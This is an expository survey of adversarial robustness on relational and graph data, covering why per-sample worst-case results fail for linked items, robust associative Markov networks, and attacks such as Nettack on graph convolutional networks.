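# Whether adversarial robustness results for independent data carry over to relational data

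## What the independence assumption does in robustness research

Adversarial robustness is the study of how well a machine learning model's predictions hold up when someone deliberately alters the data. It mainly studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that a person can hardly tell from the originals but that the model gets wrong. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, gives the well-known example of a subtly altered stop sign that a neural network classifies as a speed limit sign. Much of this research concerns images, and most of it assumes that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution, independently of the others.

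Much real data is linked. Papers cite papers, web pages point to each other, people befriend people, and rows in a company's database refer to rows in other tables, as in the databases collected in *RelBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for neural networks. In such relational data, one item's label or features carry information about another's. Using the links usually makes a classifier more accurate, but it also gives an attacker new places to interfere. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes have features, suggests that links could improve robustness, because a prediction no longer rests on one item alone, or reduce it, because altering one item could affect many others.

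### The worst case for separate samples

The usual formulation of robustness comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For every input $x$ they fix a perturbation set $\mathcal S$, which contains the alterations open to the attacker. For images this is often a limit on each pixel, which may move by at most some small amount. A model with parameters $\theta$ has a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ on an input whose true label is $y$, and ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Robust training puts the worst loss that the attacker can cause in its place:

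$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into the allowed set if it has left, and repeats. The outer minimisation, which trains the model on the altered inputs, is adversarial training. Their 2017 networks reached a robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked data) of more than 89% on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 46% on small photographs (CIFAR10).

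In this formula the maximum sits inside the average, so every image gets its own attack. To see what that takes for granted, suppose that a single attacker faces $n$ test images at once and wants the total loss to be as high as possible. Then

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n\in\mathcal S}\ \sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

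The left side cannot exceed the right, because under any joint choice of alterations each image's loss is at most its own worst loss. The right side cannot exceed the left, because the attacker can find the worst alteration of each image separately and then make all of them together.

Evaluators rely on this equality when they attack test images one at a time and report the share that the model still classifies correctly. They also rely on it when they use certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change to an image can alter the model's prediction. Each certificate covers one image, so they get a guarantee for a thousand images by counting how many have certificates.

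The second half of the argument requires that changing $x_i$ does not affect the prediction for $x_j$, and that perturbing $x_i$ does not reduce how much the attacker can perturb $x_j$. Neither condition is about probability. For a fixed model that processes one image at a time, the equality would hold even if the images were near-duplicates and so strongly dependent. Statistical independence lets us use the average over a test set to estimate the expectation in the robust loss. The phrase "i.i.d. assumption" tends to cover both statistical independence and the two conditions on the attack, but on relational data one can hold without the other.

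Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, had already shown how much separate budgets matter, even when samples are not linked. Earlier robust versions of the support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can) let every training sample move to its own worst position at the same time. Xu and colleagues thought this too pessimistic and limited the total movement instead, for example by $\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le c$. For training data that no hyperplane separates, they proved that the worst total loss is then the ordinary loss plus a single penalty, $c$ times a norm of the weight vector. If every sample could move by $c$, the attacker could add up to $n$ times that penalty, so a shared budget alone is enough to break the equality.

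### One graph, many predictions

The standard relational task is node classification. The data are one graph, with items as nodes and links as edges. Each node has a feature vector, some nodes have known labels, and the task is to predict the labels of the others. If the nodes are papers, the features typically record which words each paper contains, and the label is its topic. Classifiers benefit from homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label.

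A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's prediction by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. The founding experiments mostly use the graph convolutional network (GCN). Write $h_v$ for the current vector of node $v$, $N(v)$ for its neighbours and $d_v$ for its degree, the number of edges it has. One GCN layer then computes

$$h_v^{\text{new}}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}\;h_u W\Big),$$

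where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, the same for all nodes, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. The fraction says how much each neighbour counts. For a node of degree 3, a neighbour of degree 1 has weight $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 2}\approx 0.35$ and a neighbour of degree 99 has weight $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 100}=0.05$. Adding an edge to $v$ therefore does two things: it brings in a new neighbour's features, and it raises $d_v$, which shrinks the weight of everything that was there before.

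After $k$ layers, a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ steps of it in the graph. This region is the node's receptive field, the part of the graph that can influence its prediction. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes this neighbourhood aggregation as the mechanism behind graph neural networks in general. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) notes that researchers have since attacked graph transformers as well. The two-layer GCN is still a standard test model, however, and Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) use it in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, on the same few citation graphs as the early papers.

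Now let the attacker loose on this model. There is one graph $G$, and the perturbation set $\mathcal B(G)$ contains whole altered graphs $G'$. With $f_v(G')$ for the prediction at node $v$ and $\ell$ for the loss,

$$\max_{G'\in\mathcal B(G)}\ \sum_{v}\ell\big(f_v(G'),y_v\big)\;\le\;\sum_{v}\ \max_{G'\in\mathcal B(G)}\ell\big(f_v(G'),y_v\big).$$

The first half of the earlier argument still holds, since no node can do worse than its own worst case. The second half fails because each node's worst case may require a different altered graph, and the attacker has to choose one.

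One obstacle is the budget. Suppose two nodes are far apart and the attacker can push either into the wrong class by changing one nearby edge. With one change allowed in total, the right side counts two errors and the left side only one. Another obstacle would remain even with unlimited changes. If nodes $a$ and $b$ share a neighbour with a single numerical feature, and raising the feature spoils the prediction for $a$ while lowering it spoils the prediction for $b$, the attacker cannot do both in the same graph. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) describes the same conflict for edges, where attacking some nodes may require an edge that must be absent for the attack on others to work. The paper states the inequality for the number of predictions that stay correct, which reverses its direction, so checking nodes one at a time gives a guarantee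 that is valid but too low.

Both sides of the inequality let the attacker change the whole graph, so it does not show that links make a model safer. To spoil the prediction for one independent image, an attacker must alter that image. To spoil the prediction for one node in a graph, the attacker can alter any node in its receptive field, and Zügner and colleagues built their attack, Nettack, partly on this. Coupling therefore gives the attacker more ways to target a single node, but it forces an attacker who targets many nodes to choose between them. Which effect is larger depends on the attacker's aim and on how much the attacker may change.

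The choice also affects how attacks are designed. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, point out that an image is attacked in isolation, with its own budget. The attacker can then simply increase cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which equals $-\log p$ for a model that gives the true class probability $p$. This works poorly when all nodes of a large graph share one budget. Cross-entropy keeps growing for a node that the model already misclassifies, so an attacker who tries to increase it wastes much of the budget on such nodes. Geisler and colleagues saw this when they attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 nodes, by changing 1% of the edges. On large graphs, the loss often rose while accuracy did not change. They propose a loss that levels off once a node is clearly misclassified and that favours nodes close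 to the boundary between classes. On common datasets, this kind of replacement could double the strength of the attack. An evaluation that used the loss from image research would have made the models look more robust than they were.

Their analysis also assumes that the receptive fields of the attacked nodes do not overlap, which is a fair approximation for a small budget on a very large graph. Something like independence then returns, because only the budget links the predictions, as in the support vector machine of Xu and colleagues.

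### Attack settings and budgets

Results on graphs depend heavily on when the attacker acts and on what the model has already seen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the data that a trained model classifies. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data before or during training, and so has to anticipate which parameters the altered data will produce. An indirect attack changes a prediction without altering the target itself. Zügner and colleagues observe that with independent samples, only poisoning can do this. On a graph, evasion can do it too, by working through other nodes. A feature attack alters a node's features, and a structure attack adds or removes edges.

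Learning is transductive when the training graph includes the unlabelled test nodes, with their features and edges, and the model only has to predict their labels. It is inductive when test nodes join the graph after training. The common citation benchmarks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed) were traditionally used for transductive learning. Günnemann considers poisoning the more natural threat in that setting, because there are no future data for an evasion attacker to change, but many papers study transductive evasion anyway. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, note that this combination is odd because the test graph differs from the training graph only by the attacker's changes, so in principle the attack cannot harm a model that has memorized the clean graph.

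Then there is the question of how much the attacker may change. The usual answer is a count. A global budget $\Delta$ caps the changes in the whole graph, and a local budget $\Delta_v$ caps the changes at each node. For structure attacks, with $A$ for the adjacency matrix (the table of zeros and ones that records which nodes have an edge between them) and $A_v$ for the row of node $v$, Günnemann writes the perturbation set as all graphs with

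$$\lVert A-A'\rVert_0\le\Delta\quad\text{and}\quad \lVert A_v-A'_v\rVert_0\le\Delta_v\ \text{ for every node } v,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that differ. Local budgets do not restore the separate budgets of the image case, because an undirected edge belongs to two nodes and changing it draws on the allowance of both. (Confusingly, the literature also speaks of local and global *attacks*. Those words describe the aim, one target node or the accuracy over many, and either kind of attack can come with either kind of budget.)

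Leaving out the local budget can make an experiment hard to interpret. Gosch and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, another citation graph, where a global budget of 5% of the edges allows 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 edges. Without a local budget, an attacker can concentrate the changes and alter a node's entire neighbourhood, so its original label may no longer be right. For images, a limit per pixel largely prevents this. Mafi and colleagues still set a single total budget in their feature attacks of October 2026.

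### Three things that "non-i.i.d." can mean

Zügner and colleagues call the nodes of a graph a form of non-i.i.d. data, and later work often repeats the phrase, which covers three facts about node classification. Each can hold without the others, and each causes problems for a different part of the theory.

The sum of worst cases breaks down when predictions share inputs, which is a property of the classifier and does not require a graph. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) treats image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of one picture, as the same problem. Even a classifier of separate, independently drawn images can acquire shared inputs through test-time adaptation, in which the model adjusts itself to each batch of test images before classifying them. This helps when the test images differ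 from the training images, but it also lets malicious images affect the predictions for others in the batch. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), targeted attacks with malicious images making up 5% of a batch changed the predictions for other users' unaltered images with a success rate above 92% on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs.

Samples may also be statistically dependent, which is a property of the data source whatever the classifier. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) gives the example of a national study of American school students, who each named up to ten friends and answered hundreds of questions. A classifier that reads only one student's answers at a time has no shared inputs, so its worst-case losses add up just as they do for images. But because friends' answers resemble each other, a thousand students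 from a few circles of friends give less information about students in general than a thousand drawn separately. This makes the measured error a less reliable estimate of the expected error. Wang, Guo and Ramon (2014) warn in *Learning from Networked Examples* that ignoring such overlap can make statistics less accurate, and that keeping only the examples that share nothing wastes data.

The last of the three is the presence of test items in training, known as transductive learning. It blurs the lines between fitting a model and testing it, and between evasion and poisoning, since changing a test node changes the training data. This too occurs outside graphs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) examines defences that deliberately learn from the test inputs as they arrive, so an attacker must predict how the model will change in response to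 the attack. Such defences had withstood the standard attacks of the time, but they failed once the attack accounted for the relearning.

The combinations differ from one setting to the next:

| Setting | Predictions share inputs | Samples statistically dependent | Test items in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate images, fixed model | no | no | no |
| Separate images, test-time adaptation | yes | no | yes |
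| Papers in a citation graph, each classified from its own words, test papers held back | no | yes | no |
| GNN on a citation graph, inductive | yes | yes | no |
| GNN on a citation graph, transductive | yes | yes | yes |
| Separate molecules, one label each | no | no | no |

Most of the early experiments are in the fifth row. When a result from image research fails there, any of the three could be the cause. "Non-i.i.d." has another meaning in federated learning, where many clients train one model without pooling their data. There it means that the clients' data differ from each other, as Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024) explain in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning*.

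### Discrete changes and graphs that nobody can inspect

Günnemann gives three reasons why robustness is especially hard to analyse on graphs: the space of possible changes is complex, the data are interdependent, and it is unclear when two graphs count as similar. Only interdependence concerns the i.i.d. assumption. The other two would cause problems for an attacker or a defender even if every sample were independent, and they are easily confused with interdependence when graphs are compared with images.

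PGD depends on small steps, but an edge can only be added or removed whole, so attacks on graph structure have to relax the problem and round the answer, or search in some other way. The search space is large, since a graph of $n$ nodes has on the order of $n^2$ possible edges. Geisler and colleagues put the memory that a conventional gradient attack needs on PubMed at around 20 gigabytes. An attack on a graph may therefore fail only because the search was poor, so its failure does not by itself show that the model is robust. Attacks on text face a similar difficulty, even though text classifiers usually treat their documents as independent.

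A person can look at two photographs and confirm that they show the same stop sign, but nobody can judge the similarity of two graphs with thousands of nodes this way. Formal measures do not help much, since even the graph edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into the other, is NP-hard to compute. Researchers count changes instead, sometimes with extra conditions. Zügner and colleagues, for instance, require the altered graph to keep a similar distribution of degrees. Such conditions make a change harder to detect statistically, but they do not establish that the correct label has stayed the same, which an image researcher can do with almost no effort.

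Classifying many separate graphs is a useful control for distinguishing these factors because it involves some of them but not others. A chemist who wants to know whether each of ten thousand molecules is toxic has ten thousand samples, each a graph of atoms and bonds. Changes are discrete and similarity is hard to define, but altering one molecule does not affect the prediction for another, so the overall worst case is again the sum of the individual worst cases. Zügner and colleagues distinguish this task from their own. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this task, treating each graph as one sample and examining whether robustness on the training graphs extends to unseen graphs. If an image result also fails on separate molecules, dependence between samples does not explain the failure.

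The reverse control keeps the dependence and removes the discreteness. Some graphs have continuous node features, which an attacker can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Mafi and colleagues derived the best attack on these features for a GCN simplified by dropping its nonlinear function. They fixed a total budget and looked for the feature change that shifts the network's outputs the most. In the solution, every node's features move in the same direction, which depends only on the learned weights, and the size of the move at node $v$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d_v+1}$, which depends only on the graph. Without edges, the attacker could divide the budget among the nodes in any way and get an equally large total shift. The links therefore do not increase the worst shift by this measure, but they do determine where the attacker has to put the changes. When Mafi and colleagues replaced the degree-based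 allocation with a random one on graphs with continuous features, the damage fell by a factor of four to five. The shift in outputs does not directly measure accuracy, but it shows the effect of the links without any discrete search.

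## The first robust classifiers for linked items

Researchers asked how to defend classifiers of linked items before GNNs became the usual tool. The task was then called collective classification, which means labelling linked items jointly, so that the label chosen for one affects the labels chosen for others. Web spam was a typical application. Once search engines counted incoming links as a sign of quality, spammers posted comments on unrelated blogs with links to their own sites. In *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI*, a talk on this line of work, Lowd adds the examples of auction fraud, dishonest securities dealers and fake reviews. In each case, relationships help to expose the offenders, who may then change their behaviour to avoid detection.

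Defences for separate items already existed. Lowd gives the example of a spam filter that adds up a weight for each word. If "cheap" has weight 1.0 and "mortgage" 1.5, an email with both words scores 2.5, above the spam threshold of 1.0. If "Eugene" and "Oregon" each have weight −1.0, a spammer who adds both lowers the score to 0.5. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained classifiers to withstand a related change, the deletion of the features whose loss would hurt the classifier most. They wrote the attacker's problem as a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear constraints) and used duality to make it part of training. Each sample had its own worst deletion, so this was the separable case that Mądry and colleagues later generalised to neural networks.

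### Scoring all the labels together

The relational version of this defence builds on the associative Markov network, which Taskar, Chatalbashev and Koller, in *Learning Associative Markov Networks*, introduced in 2004 as a way to capture "guilt by association". The network gives a score to every possible labelling $y$ of the whole graph:

$$s(y;x)=\sum_i w^{y_i}\cdot x_i\;+\sum_{(i,j)\in E} r^{y_i}\,[\,y_i=y_j\,].$$

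The first sum is an ordinary linear classifier, in which $w^k$ holds the feature weights for label $k$ and $x_i$ holds the features of item $i$. The second sum adds a reward $r^k\ge 0$ for each link in $E$ whose two ends both have label $k$ (the bracket is 1 if the labels agree and 0 otherwise). The prediction is the labelling with the highest score.

Suppose that pages A and B are both spam and link to each other, and that giving them the same label adds 2 points to the total score. A's words add 3 points for the label "spam" and none for "honest", while B's words add 1 point for "honest" and none for "spam". The first column of scores in this table shows the totals before any attack. In the second column, the attacker has removed words from A that were worth 2.5 points, and in the third, the attacker has deleted the link instead.

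| Labels of A and B | Original | Words removed from A | Link deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam, spam | **5** | 2.5 | 3 |
| spam, honest | 4 | 1.5 | **4** |
| honest, honest | 3 | **3** | 1 |
| honest, spam | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model would mislabel B from its words alone, but the link to A initially corrects this. When A loses its incriminating words, the same link makes the model mislabel B as well as A, though B is unchanged. In a two-layer GCN, a change to one item can affect only items within two links of it. Here a change can spread along a path of any length, because the model chooses all the labels at once.

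Training looks for weights that give the true labelling $\hat y$ a higher score than any other. A labelling with more mistakes has to lose by more, so the required margin is $\Delta(y,\hat y)$, the number of items on which the two differ:

$$\min_{w,r}\ \tfrac12\lVert (w,r)\rVert^2+C\,\max_y\big[s(y;x)-s(\hat y;x)+\Delta(y,\hat y)\big].$$

The constant $C$ sets how much violations of the margin matter compared with keeping the weights small. With $N$ items and $K$ labels, the maximum runs over $K^N$ labellings, too many to list. Taskar and colleagues let each item take fractions of several labels and replaced each product of two label variables with a new variable that cannot exceed either of them. This makes the inner maximisation a linear program, whose dual is a minimisation over other variables with the same optimal value. Replacing the inner maximum with the dual turns training into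 a single convex quadratic program over the weights and the dual variables, which standard software can solve. For two labels, the linear program always has an optimal solution without fractions, so the relaxation does not change the maximum.

### An attacker who changes words

Torkamani and Lowd, in *Adversarial Relational Learning with Antagonistic Costs*, first treated the relational problem as a game in which the learner and the attacker take turns responding to each other. A similar procedure had worked on separate items. Links made the attacker's problem non-convex, so the procedure was not guaranteed to converge, and it kept oscillating on simulated web spam.

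They found a better route in Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*. Their attacker knows the model's weights and may flip up to $D$ binary features, such as the presence of a word on a page. The flips can be anywhere in the graph, so this is a global budget with no local one. For given weights, the attacker solves

$$\max_{y,\,x'}\ \big[s(y;x')-s(\hat y;x')+\Delta(y,\hat y)\big]\quad\text{with at most } D \text{ flips between } x \text{ and } x'.$$

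The altered features $x'$ appear in both scores, since a removed word can weaken the true labelling and an added word can strengthen a false one. The conversion then goes as follows:

1. Let each altered feature $x'_{ij}$ take any value from 0 to 1. The number of flips stays linear, because changing an original 0 costs $x'_{ij}$ and changing an original 1 costs $1-x'_{ij}$.
2. The score contains products of a feature and a label variable. Replace each with a new variable that cannot exceed either factor, as Taskar and colleagues did for pairs of labels.
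3. The attacker's problem is now a linear program. Replace it with its dual inside the training problem.

The result is again one convex quadratic program, and its number of constraints grows only linearly with the number of items and links. More realistic restrictions on the attacker, such as a separate budget for each page or a rule that only spam pages can change, require only additional linear constraints.

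Torkamani and Lowd state that this relaxation is also exact with two labels, so training finds the optimal weights against the worst-case attacker. Torkamani (2013), a report of the same title, gives the full argument. It replaces the limit on flips with a penalty for each flip, then treats every feature as an extra item linked to its page. This produces another associative Markov network, so the earlier result applies.

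The swap does not always work, however. Take two linked spam pages with a reward of 1 for agreement. On each, four words worth half a point each favour "spam", and adding a certain fifth word would give "honest" 1.5 points. The attacker has one flip. Adding the word to one page and relabelling both as honest is worth $-4+1.5+2=-0.5$, where the 2 counts the wrong labels. Relabelling only the altered page also gives $-0.5$, since it forfeits the reward, and doing nothing gives 0. But the relaxed attacker can add half a word to each page and make both half honest, which is worth $-2+1.5+1=0.5$, more than any whole-number attack achieves. In such cases the linear program overestimates the attacker. Training still guards against every real attack within the budget, but its weights may be more cautious than they need to be. It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Torkamani reports that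 every solution came out in whole numbers on news articles with four classes, where even the stated theorem gives no guarantee.

### What happened as the attacks grew

The experiments compare four classifiers that differ only in whether they use links between items and whether they train against an attacker. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) does neither. SVMInvar, an earlier robust SVM, trains against an attacker but ignores links. The associative Markov network uses links but does not train against an attacker, and the new method does both. Differences in their results can therefore be attributed to the links or to the robust training.

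There were three datasets:

- Ten synthetic graphs of 100 nodes each, with 30 binary features. Half of the nodes had features that said little about their class, so a good classifier had to use the links. An average node had eight neighbours, seven of them in its own class.
- Political blogs from the 2004 American election, labelled liberal or conservative. The original collection had 1,490 blogs with their links, to which Torkamani and Lowd added 100 informative words from crawls in 2012.
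- News articles from Reuters in four classes, with 200 words as features. The links join each article to the two others with the most similar text.

In testing, the number of features the attacker could change ranged from 0% to 25% of the number in the data. Torkamani and Lowd chose each method's settings using validation data that an attacker had altered by 0%, 10% or 20%.

The new method had the lowest error at almost every strength of attack. Tuning it for a 20% attacker when there was no attack raised the error rate by less than 1% on the synthetic graphs and on Reuters, and lowered it slightly on the blogs. Random flips, even at 25%, hardly affected any of the four classifiers. The ordinary Markov network did better than SVMInvar under weak attacks and much worse under strong ones. On the blogs, its error jumped in one or two of the eight rounds of cross-validation, when so many blogs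 had the wrong label that the links spread the mistakes. In those rounds, the network did worse than an SVM that ignored links.

Relational classifiers were more robust than classifiers that label each item separately when the attack budget was small, but less robust when it was large. Robust training raised the budget at which links began to hurt, enough that the new method kept its advantage throughout the tested range.

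Torkamani and Lowd attacked each model separately, using that model's own weights, which makes the comparison fairer than many later ones. Finding the flips that cause the most errors is generally NP-hard, so the attacker instead maximises the margin loss, the same loss that the robust method minimises in training. This loss can keep growing on items that are already misclassified, a weakness that Geisler and colleagues later found in cross-entropy. A better attack might therefore have caused more errors in all four classifiers. The Reuters links are also somewhat artificial, because they are derived from the text but stay fixed when the attacker changes the words.

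### Robustness as a limit on the weights

The learned weights suggested why the method worked. The ordinary network put very high weights on a few words, while the robust one spread its weights more evenly, with a visible ceiling. An attacker with a fixed number of flips cannot gain much if no word has a large weight.

Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, turned this into a theorem. They let the attacker shift the difference between two labellings' feature totals by a vector $\delta$ of limited size, instead of altering the data directly. If the absolute entries of $\delta$ may add up to at most $B$, the greatest change in the score difference is

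$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_1\le B} w\cdot\delta \;=\; B\,\max_j |w_j|,$$

because the attacker does best by spending everything on the largest weight. Training against this attacker is the same as ordinary training plus a penalty on the largest weight, with no attacker to simulate. Xu and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for separate samples with a shared budget. Here it holds for any prediction with linked parts, provided that the model scores it linearly.

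This version could also include changes to links. Each feature total is a count, such as the number of links between two liberal blogs, and altering one link changes that count by at most one. Torkamani (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, sets one budget for words and another for links, and derives the penalty from both. The drawback is that $\delta$ need not correspond to any graph the attacker could produce, so the training may guard against impossible attacks. In the experiment, Torkamani trained on the blogs of 2004 and tested on every year from 2003 to 2013. The robust and ordinary models did about equally well on 2004, but in other years the robust model often had a substantially lower error. This shows that the penalty helps when political vocabulary changes over time, but the test had no attacker, so it does not measure how well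 the model withstands deliberate changes to links.

### An attacker who changes links

The 2013 method left out changes to links because Torkamani and Lowd expected that a direct treatment would almost certainly be non-convex. An added word favours one label, so it can act as an extra neighbour with that label, but a link only makes the two items it connects more likely to share a label. Its value to the attacker therefore depends on both labels at once.

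Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) took up this problem in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, giving every link a variable $e_{ij}$ that is 1 if the attacker keeps the link and 0 if they delete it. The link part of the score then contains products of three unknowns, $y_i^k\,y_j^k\,e_{ij}$, where $y_i^k$ is 1 if item $i$ has label $k$. The attacker has to choose the deletions and the false labelling together, and all the variables must be whole numbers. In the example of pages A and B, deleting the link helps if the attacker wants only B to look honest. If the attacker wants both to look honest, the link supports the false labelling as much as the true one, so deleting it gains nothing.

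Attackers can also add links, and there are many more missing links than existing ones. To keep the search manageable, Zhou and Vorobeychik allow new links only between items with different true labels, reasoning that links within a class would normally help the classifier.

The remaining steps are the established ones. The method replaces each triple product with a new variable that cannot exceed any of the three factors, drops the whole-number requirement, and again uses duality to obtain a convex quadratic program. This time the relaxation is not claimed to be exact. The program minimises an upper bound on the robust training loss, which leaves open how far the bound can exceed the true loss.

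To answer it, Zhou and Vorobeychik round the fractional attack at random. Each round draws a label, a choice between keeping and deleting, and a threshold between 0 and 1. Every undecided item or link whose fraction for that choice reaches the threshold then takes it. An item receives each label with a probability equal to its fraction. For a link to count towards a label $k$, both ends must receive $k$ and the link must survive, and this happens with a probability of at least $1/(K+4)$ times the relaxed value. From this they derive that the relaxed optimum exceeds the true one by at most

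$$\frac{K+3}{K+4}\;C\,|E|\,\epsilon,$$

where $|E|$ is the number of links and $\epsilon$ is the largest link reward in the optimal model. This is a weak guarantee. Even a rounding that earned nothing from surviving links would give a bound of $C|E|\epsilon$, so with two labels the analysis improves on that by only a sixth, and the bound grows with the graph. The evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

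Training against the worst case and using duality to remove the inner maximum thus worked for linked pages as well as separate emails. The attacker's problem had to change to include a false labelling of the entire graph and a budget shared by all items, and it became harder to solve. The method also works only if links favour giving both items the same label, which rules out relations such as the one between a fraudster and a victim.

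### Comparison with graph neural networks

Zhou and Vorobeychik used four datasets, each with two classes, 852 to 1,192 items, and 838 to 2,282 links. Cora and CiteSeer have real citation links. In Reuters and WebKB, a set of university web pages, they linked each item to the three items with the most similar text, so it is hard to see how an attacker could delete a link without changing the text. They split each dataset evenly into training and test items, and tuned the robust network for an attacker who changes 10% of the links.

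Once the attacker had changed a small share of the links, the ordinary Markov network became less accurate than an SVM that used no links. The robust network lost accuracy much more slowly and remained more accurate than the SVM even when the attacker changed a fairly large share of the links. Attacks did more damage when Zhou and Vorobeychik removed some words from the data, since the classifier then had to rely more on the links.

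They also compared the robust network with a GCN. On unaltered data, the robust network was slightly less accurate than the GCN on WebKB but more accurate on Reuters, where about 10% of the links join articles of different classes. The GCN improved when they removed many of these misleading links. The robust network therefore seems to lose some accuracy when the links are very reliable and gain some when they are not.

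The comparison looks much more one-sided under attack. Zhou and Vorobeychik used Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 poisoning attack on links, which severely reduced the GCN's accuracy. A GCN trained against attacks did not withstand it either. The robust Markov network was almost unaffected, although it was not trained to resist poisoning.

But Zügner and Günnemann had designed that attack for GCNs. Zhou and Vorobeychik applied it separately to the training graph and the test graph, then trained the Markov network on the altered links. The result shows that an attack on one kind of model need not transfer to another, which matters when the attacker doesn't know which model is in use. It does not show how well the robust network would withstand poisoning designed for it. Their attack on Markov networks also reduced the GCN's accuracy, though generally by much less than the attack made for GCNs.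 A fair ranking would require testing each model against an adaptive attack, one designed for that model, with the same budget and at the same stage of training. Torkamani and Lowd had come close to this in 2013 because all four of their classifiers were linear and one linear program could attack them all, but a Markov network and a GCN have no such attack in common.

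## Changing a prediction through a node's neighbours

The attacks on Markov networks aimed to cause as many errors as possible. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack, an attack on GNNs that tries to make the network misclassify one node chosen by the attacker, called the target. They could not predict whether the attack would succeed, because links might protect the target by pooling evidence from many nodes or might expose it to changes made elsewhere in the graph.

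They tested two versions of the attack. In a direct attack, the attacker changes the target's own features and edges. In an indirect attack, which they call an influencer attack, the attacker controls only some other nodes. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change how a website classifies another account that the fraudster cannot access.

### How Nettack chooses its changes

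In the transductive setting, the network trains on the graph that the attacker has altered. An exact search would have to retrain it for every possible combination of changes. Zügner and colleagues attack a simpler stand-in model instead, then check whether the altered graph also fools the real network. The stand-in is a two-layer GCN without its nonlinear function $\sigma$. Its two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores of all nodes are

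$$S=\hat A^2XW.$$

Here $X$ contains the nodes' features, and $\hat A$ contains the GCN's neighbour weights: $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$ if $u$ and $v$ are linked or are the same node, and zero otherwise. The entry $[\hat A^2]_{tu}$ is the total weight with which the features of node $u$ reach the target $t$ in two rounds of aggregation. The attacker learns $W$ from the unaltered graph, keeps it fixed, and tries to maximise

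$$\max_{c\ne y}\,S_{tc}-S_{ty},$$

where $y$ is the target's label. Once this gap is positive, the stand-in misclassifies the target.

The search is greedy. Nettack computes the gap that would result from each permitted change to an edge or a feature, makes the change with the largest result, and repeats this on the altered graph until the budget runs out. Changing one edge affects few entries of $\hat A^2$, so there is no need to recompute the whole matrix for each candidate. Features are simpler still. Adding word $i$ to node $u$ shifts the gap between class $c$ and the true class by

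$$[\hat A^2]_{tu}\,(W_{ic}-W_{iy}),$$

which is the weight of $u$ on the target, times how much more the word favours $c$ than $y$. A greedy search can miss two changes that only work together, so a stronger attack may exist even where Nettack fails.

The attacker must also make changes that are hard to notice. Besides the condition on the distribution of degrees, Zügner and colleagues allow a node to gain a word only if that word often occurs with the node's existing words elsewhere in the data. Without this rule, Nettack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

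### Direct and indirect attacks

The experiment used two citation graphs, Cora-ML and CiteSeer, and a graph of political blogs from 2004. For each of five random splits, Zügner and colleagues labelled 20% of the nodes, half for training and half for validation. They chose 40 targets among the test nodes that the stand-in classified correctly: the 10 with the widest margin, the 10 with the narrowest, and 20 at random. The attacker could make as many changes as the target's degree plus two. In the indirect attack, the attacker controlled five random neighbours of the target.

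After each attack, they trained a new network on the altered graph and checked its prediction for the target. For comparison, they also ran a random attack that used the same budget to add edges from the target to nodes with other labels. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly.

| | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
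| Direct attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Random edges to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Indirect attack | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

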